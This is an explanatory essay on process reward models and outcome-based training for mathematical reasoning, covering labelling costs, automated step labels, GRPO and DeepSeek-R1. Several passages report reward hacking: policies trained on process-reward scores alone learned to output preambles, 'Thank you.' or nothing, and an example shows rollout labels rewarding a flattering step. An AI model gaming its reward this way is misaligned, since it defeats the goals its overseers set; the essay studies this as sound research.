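The experiment uses the same number of solutions for process and outcome supervision, but does not equalise the cost of labelling them. The difference in cost mattered little when a model supplied the labels, but it would matter a great deal if people had to.

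### Labelling fewer solutions

Active learning means choosing which examples to label by how much the model is likely to learn from them. OpenAI tested its selection strategy with the small models. It trained a selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 further solutions to each problem. OpenAI used these scores to choose which solutions the large PRM would label. Of those chosen, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions the selector rated highest, and 20% were the highest-rated of the remaining solutions, whether right or wrong.

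Lightman and colleagues estimate from the slopes of the performance curves that this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection, so a developer could reach the same performance with about 62% fewer labels. The gain seemed to shrink with the largest training set, which used 200 of every 1,000 solutions and left the selector less to choose from.

They also tried retraining the selector as labels came in, as they had done while collecting PRM800K. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. The 2.6-fold figure is therefore evidence for choosing convincing wrong answers to label, but not for the repeated retraining used in collecting PRM800K.

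Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, found a similar saving without using the answer key to choose which solutions to label. Their PRM has several output heads that each predict whether a step is correct. They send a solution for labelling only if, at some step up to the first predicted mistake, the heads disagree or their average prediction is uncertain. With a language model as the labeller, the PRM matched the ProcessBench score of one trained on all 100,000 solutions, at half the labelling cost. Selecting by uncertainty should also suit subjects without checkable answers, though they tested it only on mathematics.

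### Why OpenAI and DeepMind got different results

Lightman and colleagues think their larger number of step labels explains most of the difference between their result and DeepMind's. In their small-scale curves, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind made. With more step labels, process supervision performs better. On this account, the model's strength matters less, because the small models also benefited.

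Problem difficulty probably contributed too. Faulty solutions reach the right answer more often on MATH than on grade-school problems, so outcome labels are a poorer guide to whether the steps are correct. The large PRM's verdicts outperformed the answer key, which fits this explanation. Neither study varied problem difficulty and the number of labels separately, so they can't show how much each contributed.

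### What the negative tax leaves out

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the ...". The experiments support the claim for one part of the tax, the accuracy of the chosen answers. A PRM of this kind also takes about as much compute to run as an ORM, since either can score a solution in a single pass. Because the PRM chose better answers, it could match the ORM's best score with fewer than 1,860 solutions, which would save compute.

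Labels are a different matter. Jan Leike, one of the study's co-authors, counts payment for human feedback as a development tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, and here only process supervision needed any. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) gives a formula for how the labelling grows. With $N$ problems, $n$ solutions to each and $m$ steps per solution, and one known answer per problem, the number of labels is of the order of

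$$\text{process: } Nn(m-1) + N \qquad\qquad \text{outcome: } N$$

For PRM800K, $N$ is 12,000, $Nn$ is 75,000 and $m$ is about 10.7. That gives roughly 740,000 labels for process supervision and 12,000 for outcome supervision. MATH already included the 12,000 answers.

OpenAI didn't report the total labelling hours, but they are easy to estimate. At 30 seconds per label, 800,000 labels take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. At 10 seconds they take about 2,200 hours, and at 40 seconds about 8,900. The labeller of the greatest-common-factor problem spent 278 seconds on seven labels, about 40 seconds each, though one record is weak evidence of the average. At 40 dollars an hour, the 30-second estimate comes to about 270,000 dollars, before the cost of recruiting, training and checking labellers. That is a lot for a university group but not for a company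 training models like GPT-4.

Leike also argues that most of the development cost of alignment doesn't grow with model size, so a dataset like this should become relatively cheaper as models grow. But the labels must stay useful for new models, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), researchers using Google's PaLM 2 models found PRM800K "largely ineffective", probably because GPT-4's solutions differ from PaLM 2's. They switched to labels from rollouts rather than pay for new human labels.

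Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Stop Summation*. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions written by a different model. This method scored 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. The labels can therefore be useful for other models, but a developer can't assume they will be.

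The largest gap in the claim is that OpenAI never trained a policy against its PRM. Its announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but OpenAI trained only the reward models in its experiments. Lightman and colleagues call reinforcement learning a natural next step that they deliberately left out. They also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the study doesn't measure whether process supervision reduced trace error.

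The omission matters because a policy in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, whereas a fixed generator never adapts to them. Cheng and colleagues trained three policies against their PRM. When they credited each reasoning step with the sum of its own and later scores, as is usual in reinforcement learning, one policy collapsed after 25 training steps. It had learned to write introductory "thinking" passages, which scored well, instead of attempting the solution.

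They got better results when they credited each step with the lowest score among that step and all later ones, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for policies trained on process reward model (PRM) scores, on whether the final answer was correct, or on PRM scores plus answer checks for a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answers only | PRM and some answers |
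|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on PRM scores alone roughly tied with training on answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many steps. These figures favor PRM-only training, though, because Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, and every PRM-only run eventually ended in reward hacking. In one run this began around step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The hacked policies produced outputs such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores without being able to account for the missing solution.

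Adding a few answer checks made training more stable and gave all three models their best average. On these results, the accuracy tax of process supervision in training is about zero, and combining it with outcome supervision can beat using either alone. The drawback is more engineering, since someone must design the credit rule and watch for reward hacking. By then, training on answers alone had brought the Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy to 79.4% on OpenAI's 500 test problems with a single attempt at each.

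*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later found the same weakness when it used the same credit rule with a conventionally trained PRM. Training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A PRM trained without step labels held up better, and the smaller model scored four points higher with it than with training on correct answers. How well a PRM withstands optimisation therefore doesn't depend only on the quality of human step labels.

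### Beyond mathematics

OpenAI limited its claim to mathematics and said it didn't know how broadly the results would generalise. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) by training ORMs and PRMs from the same base models. In mathematics, where both were trained on PRM800K, the PRMs were better at picking correct solutions, as OpenAI had found. On a benchmark covering 14 subjects, including law, history and biology, the two did about equally well.

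Worse labels may explain part of this. Expert step labels are expensive in fields like law and medicine, so Lee and colleagues used labels from a language model. When they flipped some of the labels in PRM800K, the PRM's performance fell sharply. In their comparison, process supervision lost its advantage with labels that a developer could easily afford. It may still have an advantage in these subjects with careful human labels, but they did not test this.

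Longer solutions also make PRM scores less accurate. The logarithm of OpenAI's product score is a sum with one term per step, $\log S = \sum_t \log p_t$. If the errors in these terms are independent and each has variance $v$, the error in the sum has variance $Kv$ for a solution with $K$ steps. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result under weaker assumptions. They show that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least linearly with length, while an ORM's has a bound that doesn't depend on length.

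Supervising only up to the first error also teaches the PRM that a solution can't recover from a mistake, although reasoning models often notice an error and correct it. In the ProcessBench data that Lee and colleagues examined, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer, and PRMs did particularly badly on these. Some of these solutions had corrected the mistake and others had been lucky. A safety-minded overseer would want the PRM to reject the lucky ones, but a test that checks only final answers counts those rejections as errors.

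## Replacing human step labels with labels computed from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so much of the later work computes step labels from final answers instead. In December 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced Math-Shepherd, a method that does this at scale with rollouts.

### Eight rollouts per step

Wang and colleagues sampled up to 30 solutions to each training problem, 15 from each of two models. A third model, the completer, then finished the solution eight times from each step. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions, 170,000 to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with no human labelling.

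Suppose a model attempts the plumber's problem and subtracts the cost of the parts instead of adding it. The rollouts might turn out as follows.

| Step | Rollouts that reach 155 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 hours | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4.5 × 40 = 180 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 180 − 25 = 155 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 155 − 50 = 105 | none needed | 0 | 0 |

The soft labels fall sharply at the mistake, but the hard labels don't show it, because one rollout from the third step left out the deposit and gave 155 as the bill.

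The number of generated tokens is easy to work out. Let a solution have $K$ steps of $\ell$ tokens each, and let the completer write $n$ rollouts per step. If the rollouts are about as long as the original solution, each one from step $t$ has $K-t$ steps left to write, so the total is

$$n\,\ell \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} (K-t) \;=\; \frac{n\,\ell\,K(K-1)}{2}$$

which is $n(K-1)/2$ times the length of the solution. At 30 tokens per step, the four-step solution above has 120 tokens, and labelling it takes 1,440 more. For an eleven-step solution, about the average length in OpenAI's dataset, the labels take 40 times as many tokens as the solution itself.

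This still costs far less than human labelling. If Math-Shepherd's solutions averaged seven steps and 200 tokens, the completer had to generate about 2.1 billion tokens. That takes about five days at 5,000 tokens per second, a plausible rate for a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU. People labelling the same three million steps at 30 seconds each would need about 26,000 hours. Wang and colleagues list the computing cost as a limitation of their method but consider it far lower than the cost of human annotation.

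Training with these labels improved on outcome supervision, including in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not tried. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with rewards from either an ORM or a PRM. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the ORM and to 33.0% with the PRM. On GSM8K, it reached 81.8% with the ORM and 84.1% with the PRM. Process supervision therefore gave slightly higher accuracy than outcome supervision, and neither required human labeling because both kinds of label came from an answer key.

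Wang and colleagues also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the manual labels 86% of the time. More rollouts made the hard labels worse, because each rollout is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. The labels were also much worse when the completer's training data excluded the problems it was completing.

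### Searching for the first mistake

If a PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake, most of these rollouts are unnecessary. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a Google method that reduces the number of rollouts by using binary search. Given a solution with a wrong answer, the program runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. In a solution of 16 pieces, this finds the mistake in four checks, or 32 rollouts, whereas checking every piece takes about 120. In general, the number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the number of steps rather than in proportion to it.

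OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree, so that a rollout with a wrong answer can become the next solution to search. It prioritises wrong rollouts from points where most other rollouts succeed, since these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 training examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. But many of these examples share their opening steps, so they are probably less varied than the same number from separate solutions. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the 15 million.

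The gain in accuracy was modest. A version of Google's Gemini Pro solved 67.2% of OpenAI's 500 test problems by majority vote over 64 solutions. Weighting the votes by the scores of a PRM trained on human labels raised this to 67.6%. Training the PRM on OmegaPRM's labels instead raised it to 69.4%.

In OmegaPRM, Luo and colleagues treat any run of consecutive tokens as a step, and cut solutions into pieces about a sixteenth of the average solution length. A human overseer could hardly approve or reject half an equation, but these steps don't need to make sense to a reader because the program only checks whether the text so far can still lead to the right answer.

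### Finding wrong steps

Both teams reported that PRMs trained on their labels did better than one trained on OpenAI's human labels, but they compared the PRMs by how often the system ended up with the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team also measured how well such models find wrong steps, and on that measure the ranking reversed. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of labels. The model-judge labels came from a 72-billion-parameter language model, which read the same 860,000 solutions that the team had labelled by rollouts.

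| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (OpenAI's data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks. Majority voting scored 66.2% on this measure, so none of the four PRMs was worth using to choose among eight answers. The PRMs differ much more clearly on ProcessBench. Human labels gave the best result there with the fewest solutions, but those solutions were different from the ones used for the other PRMs, and OpenAI had chosen them for being misleading. The comparison between Qwen's rollouts and the model judge is cleaner because only the labels differed, and judging the steps again worked better than computing their success rates.

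The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the mistake in an average of 3.8% of ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Rollout labels may therefore do little to reduce trace error, even when they improve accuracy.

A wrong step can get a good label if the completer ignores the mistake, corrects it later, or makes a second mistake that cancels it out. Under the hard rule, one such rollout is enough. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a good step can get a bad label because every rollout from it fails. If each rollout has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. This may be why the PRM trained on Qwen's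 rollouts correctly identified only 54% of the error-free solutions to ProcessBench's hardest problems, while the one trained on human labels identified 86%.

Newer reasoning models make the problem worse because they often check and repair their own work. A wrong step can get a good label because the completer noticed the error and fixed it, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls "reflection-induced overestimation." The label depends on the completer as well as the step, so a stronger completer can give more wrong steps a good label.

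Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by keeping only solutions for which the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger filtered dataset, their final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 from human labels alone. So automatic labels can produce a better error detector than human labels, but the labels here relied partly on a model that judged the steps.

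Testing PRMs only by best-of-N can also hide what they have learned. In several open PRMs, including the original Math-Shepherd model, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest step score at the final step, which states the answer. Because the lowest score largely determines a solution's rank, these PRMs worked much like ORMs. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for PRMs trained on rollouts, the final step's score alone ranked solutions better than the product or minimum of all the step scores. This makes sense if each score predicts eventual success, since the last prediction is based on the whole solution. The product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements, whose scores concern one step each.

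### Rewarding progress instead of position

A soft label mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. In the plumber example, the second step scores 0.875, but the first step already had a success rate of 0.75. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose rewarding the difference instead:

$$\text{progress}_t = Q^\mu(x, z_1, \dots, z_t) - Q^\mu(x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

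Here $Q^\mu$ is the chance that a model $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer from that point. The second step now earns 0.125, and the mistaken third step earns 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75. Training adds a weighted version of this reward to the outcome reward. A useful step can therefore earn credit even in a solution that later goes wrong, which encourages the policy to keep exploring promising approaches.

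The prover should differ from the policy. Outcome-based reinforcement learning already credits steps, on average, with the policy's own progress, so adding the same quantity again provides no new information. A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from almost any point and every step's progress is therefore close to zero. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 20% to 40%. A prover that samples the policy four times and always recognises a correct attempt goes from 59% to 87%, a clearer signal because the gain is 28 points instead of 20. With 32 attempts, the prover succeeds more than 99.9% of the time both before and after the step, which leaves almost no signal.

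Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained a verifier to predict progress and used it to guide a search, which repeatedly sampled next steps and kept the most promising partial solutions. The search was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, and used compute 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM and needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier automated PRMs had gained only 1–2%. The sample count excludes the rollouts used to train the verifier.

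The search results may not hold for other PRMs. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*) guided several kinds of search with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and found no significant improvement over best-of-N, although the searches used more compute. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success, especially late in a solution. With only 23 problems, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, the result fits the Qwen team's distinction between judging a step and predicting where it leads, since a PRM may be good at one and bad at the other.

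Setlur and colleagues reject the idea that process rewards should mainly measure whether steps are correct. They argue that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the right answer. In their experiments, rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success from that point led the policy to rephrase the question repeatedly without solving it. The prover could succeed from a rephrased question as easily as from the original, so these steps kept their high scores.

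### Step rewards without step labels

Labelling by rollouts requires even more compute in reinforcement learning, because the PRM needs new labels as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes about ten times as many rollouts per step as sampling whole solutions. The paper's method, PRIME, needs neither rollouts from each step nor a separate labelling stage.

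PRIME uses two language models that start out the same. One stays fixed as a reference. The other learns to predict whether solutions have correct answers, and its reward for token $w_i$ is

$$r_i = \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}{p_{\text{ref}}(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}$$

where $p_\phi$ is the trained model's probability for the token, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the scale. These rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training pushes the total up for correct solutions and down for wrong ones. If the trained model considers a token twice as likely as the reference does, the token earns $\beta \log 2$. If it considers the token half as likely, the reward is $-\beta \log 2$. The score for the whole solution thus divides into a reward for every token, although no one has labelled any part of it.

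During reinforcement learning, the policy writes solutions, a program checks their answers, and the reward model is updated on those solutions before scoring them. Running this reward model takes about as much compute as running an ORM. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9% over outcome rewards alone and needed 2.5 times fewer samples to reach a given level of performance. Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model during training was essential. The updates make it harder for the policy to get high scores for text that leads to wrong answers, but not for bad reasoning that leads to right ones.

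These token rewards may help training even if they don't judge the reasoning well. The Qwen team tested two PRMs that Cui and colleagues had trained by the same implicit method, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, far below the 56.5 scored by a PRM trained on human labels. Earlier, in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added Math-Shepherd's step labels to a model trained only on outcomes and saw no further improvement. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a complete solution, although the method then relies on scores for incomplete ones.

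### Cheaper labels in 2026

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace rollouts with a direct look at the model's probabilities. Their method measures how much a step raises the probability of the correct answer $a^*$, then subtracts the average change for $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde a_m$:

$$r_t = \log \frac{p(a^* \mid x, z_t)}{p(a^* \mid x)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde a_m \mid x, z_t)}{p(\tilde a_m \mid x)}$$

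If a step raises the probability of 155 from 10% to 40%, the first term is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If it also halves the probability of each wrong answer, the second term adds 0.69, for a reward of about 2.08. A step that makes all the answers more likely by the same factor has a reward of zero. When Lee, Hong and Lee used only the term for the correct answer, the PRM's ProcessBench score fell from 39.5 to 15.5.

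The method generated 98% fewer tokens than eight rollouts per step and took 84% less time. The time saving is smaller because the model must still process the problem, the step and each candidate answer. The new labels also produced better PRMs. When trained on the same 80,000 solutions, PRMs scored 34.6 on ProcessBench with the new labels and 27.7 with rollout labels, and best-of-8 accuracy on MATH was 50.4% against 45.4%. Scores for early steps were noisy, so Lee, Hong and Lee also tried using rollouts for the first step and the new method for the rest. This raised the ProcessBench score to 36.8 and still saved 70% of the time. They have not used these rewards to train a policy, so it isn't yet clear how well the rewards withstand reward hacking.

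Other papers try to get more from existing labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses statistics from existing rollouts to select the most useful training examples, with no further model calls. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trains PRMs by contrasting steps with one another, adding difficult negative examples that need no new human labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on outcome labels and has it learn to divide credit among the steps.

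### Steps that work and steps that an overseer endorses

Labelling is now a small part of the cost of process supervision wherever an answer key exists. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't label steps without one, and Math-Shepherd, progress rewards, PRIME and the contrastive method also need one. These methods save the most labour on tasks where outcome supervision was already possible. They provide no labels for Ought's examples of long-range forecasts and policy decisions.

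Rollout labels remain "anchored to the final target", as Yang and colleagues put it. This matters more outside mathematics, for example when an assistant is trained on users' satisfaction ratings. If one of its steps is to flatter the user, and seven of eight conversations continued from that step end in a top rating, the step gets a label of 0.875. An overseer who read the same step and disapproved of flattery would give it 0, whatever the ratings. In Google DeepMind's later MONA experiments, reward hacking returned when approval was computed from rollouts in this way. Of the automatic labeling methods compared here, only the model judge evaluates whether the step itself is sound.

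## DeepSeek-R1 and training on correct answers alone

A developer with an answer key can also skip step labels and have a program reward correct answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released two models trained largely this way. R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, without graded steps or worked solutions to imitate. R1, the version meant for users, received further training to make its reasoning readable and improve its performance on other tasks. DeepSeek tried process reward models during the project and abandoned them.

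### Comparing each solution with its group

GRPO, the training method behind both models, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy. The value model predicts the final reward from a partial solution and is usually about as large as the policy itself. GRPO replaces it with the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem. If a group has $G$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of each solution is

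$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i \Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is a solution's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to make a good solution more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely before the next round of sampling. $D_i$ measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and $\beta$ weights the penalty for this. DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. It set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. For R1, it set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a good solution could become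 eleven times as likely before clipping took effect.

GRPO also simplifies the engineering because it can keep fewer models in memory. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PPO with a learned reward needs four: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. GRPO with a program as the grader needs only the policy and the reference.

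*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a further reason for dropping the value model. In a long reasoning trace, a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial trace. The same difficulty affects PRMs trained on rollouts, because they also predict success from a partial solution. On MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after tuning.

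DeepSeek had earlier found an advantage for process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* describes two versions of GRPO, one with an ORM that scores whole solutions and one with a PRM that scores every step. In the PRM version, each token's credit is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The PRM version did better on both benchmarks in a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But both graders were learned models, so the test doesn't show that a PRM beats a program that checks answers. DeepSeek also capped solutions at 1,024 tokens when it trained the project's main model, far below the limits it later used for R1-Zero.

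### Sixteen attempts at each question

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and put no other conditions on the reasoning.

Each solution received an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. Science questions were multiple-choice, so it only had to check the chosen option. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags, regardless of its content.

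The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Suppose the question is the plumber's bill. Four solutions give the correct answer, 155, in the right format, eleven give a wrong answer in the right format, and one gives a wrong answer and leaves out the tags. If the rewards for answer and format are each 1 or 0, the average total is 1.19 and the standard deviation is 0.53.

| Solutions | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
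|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with the right answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.54 |
| 11 with a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |
| 1 with a wrong answer and no tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong step in a solution that reaches the correct answer. *VeriGate* (2026) cites this uniform credit as a reason for adding process supervision to GRPO.

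As the policy improves, training shifts from putting most weight on rare successes to putting most weight on rare failures. Once 14 of the 16 solutions are right and all of them use the tags, each correct solution gets only +0.38, while each of the two wrong ones gets −2.65.

DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy with a single attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

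The reasoning traces grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. DeepSeek counted words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the late change may therefore be due to the higher limit.

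### What the base model already knew

Training on correct answers alone worked for only some base models. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their solutions grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

Size isn't the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and the trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. Qwen2-Math-7B dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first of the new reasoning models, so the improvement is unlikely to come from such models' outputs in its training data.

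A weak starting model also gets less information from each group. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

For $p$ = 15.6%, R1-Zero's initial accuracy on AIME, this is 93%. For $p$ = 1%, it is only 15%, so the accuracy reward would provide no signal in 85% of groups. A PRM could still distinguish better from worse attempts in those groups. Process supervision might therefore save compute here, although DeepSeek doesn't attribute the small models' failure to the lack of signal.

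DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text also contained a great deal of written reasoning, including many mathematical solutions and programs, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure lets the base model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. *DeepSeekMath* had similarly reported that reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not the share of problems with at least one correct solution among several attempts. R1-Zero shows that a developer can omit step labels during reinforcement learning, but the model still relied on written reasoning during pretraining.

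### Five million solutions and the price of reading them

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions and 512 solutions per step. That comes to

$$10{,}400 \times 512 = 5{,}324{,}800$$

solutions, about 71 times as many as people labelled for OpenAI's PRM800K. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. It prices the run at 202,000 dollars, assuming a rental cost of two dollars per chip-hour, or about four cents per solution.

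Having people grade the steps would have cost far more. If each solution needed 10.7 labels, the average in PRM800K, and each label took 30 seconds, the 57 million labels would take about 473,000 hours, or roughly 270 years of full-time work for one person. At $40 an hour, they would cost $19 million. About 2,400 labellers would have to work around the clock to keep pace with the 198-hour run.

Even this estimate is low, because reasoning models write much longer solutions. In the data that DeepSeek later collected to train R1, mathematical samples averaged about 6,100 tokens. A person would need around 20 minutes to read one. At 30 tokens per step, it would contain about 200 steps. By the formula for Math-Shepherd's method, labelling each step with eight rollouts would take almost 800 times as many tokens as the solution. Binary search would cut the number of rollouts per solution from about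 1,600 to about 64, which is still a lot for a training set of millions.

But process supervision can use human grades for only a sample of the training solutions. OpenAI labeled a sample once, trained a PRM on it, and used the PRM to grade the rest. The rough estimate for PRM800K's labels was $270,000, close to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1 and R1-Zero together, so buying a dataset of that size would have about doubled the published training cost.

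A set of labels like OpenAI's would have added a far smaller percentage to the cost of building the model from scratch. The 294,000 dollars excludes DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours and cost about 5.3 million dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. The labels would cost about 5% of that, so their price alone doesn't rule out process supervision at this scale. A larger uncertainty is whether a PRM trained on short solutions could judge traces of several thousand tokens from a different model.

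### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It acknowledges that they are good at choosing among finished solutions and can help guide a search, but it found their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning small compared with the extra computation. It doesn't report figures for the benefit or the added computation, or say how it trained the PRM. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable" of producing good reasoning models. Its objections to PRMs are the difficulty of defining steps, judging them, and preventing reward hacking.

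Defining a step is harder in general reasoning than in a school solution with one calculation per line. In one trace, R1-Zero squares an equation twice and expands the result, all with valid algebra, then writes "Wait, wait" and "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation. A labeller would have to decide whether the abandoned work was a mistake, a dead end or useful exploration. Rollouts avoid part of this problem, since Luo and colleagues could cut solutions at almost arbitrary points and still estimate the chance of success. The problem is much more serious for a human overseer, who has to understand a step to approve it.

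Judging a step is difficult even once its boundaries are clear. DeepSeek argues that automatic labels may not be good enough and that human labels don't scale. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, although its source is a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. The objection is weaker now, because R1 did better than most models trained for the task when Feng and colleagues asked it to find wrong steps. A developer can therefore now get reasonable step judgements without a large human dataset.

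DeepSeek's last objection is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more compute and complicates training. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the point about reward hacking, which eventually occurred in all their runs that used PRM scores alone. Later work has tested several remedies.

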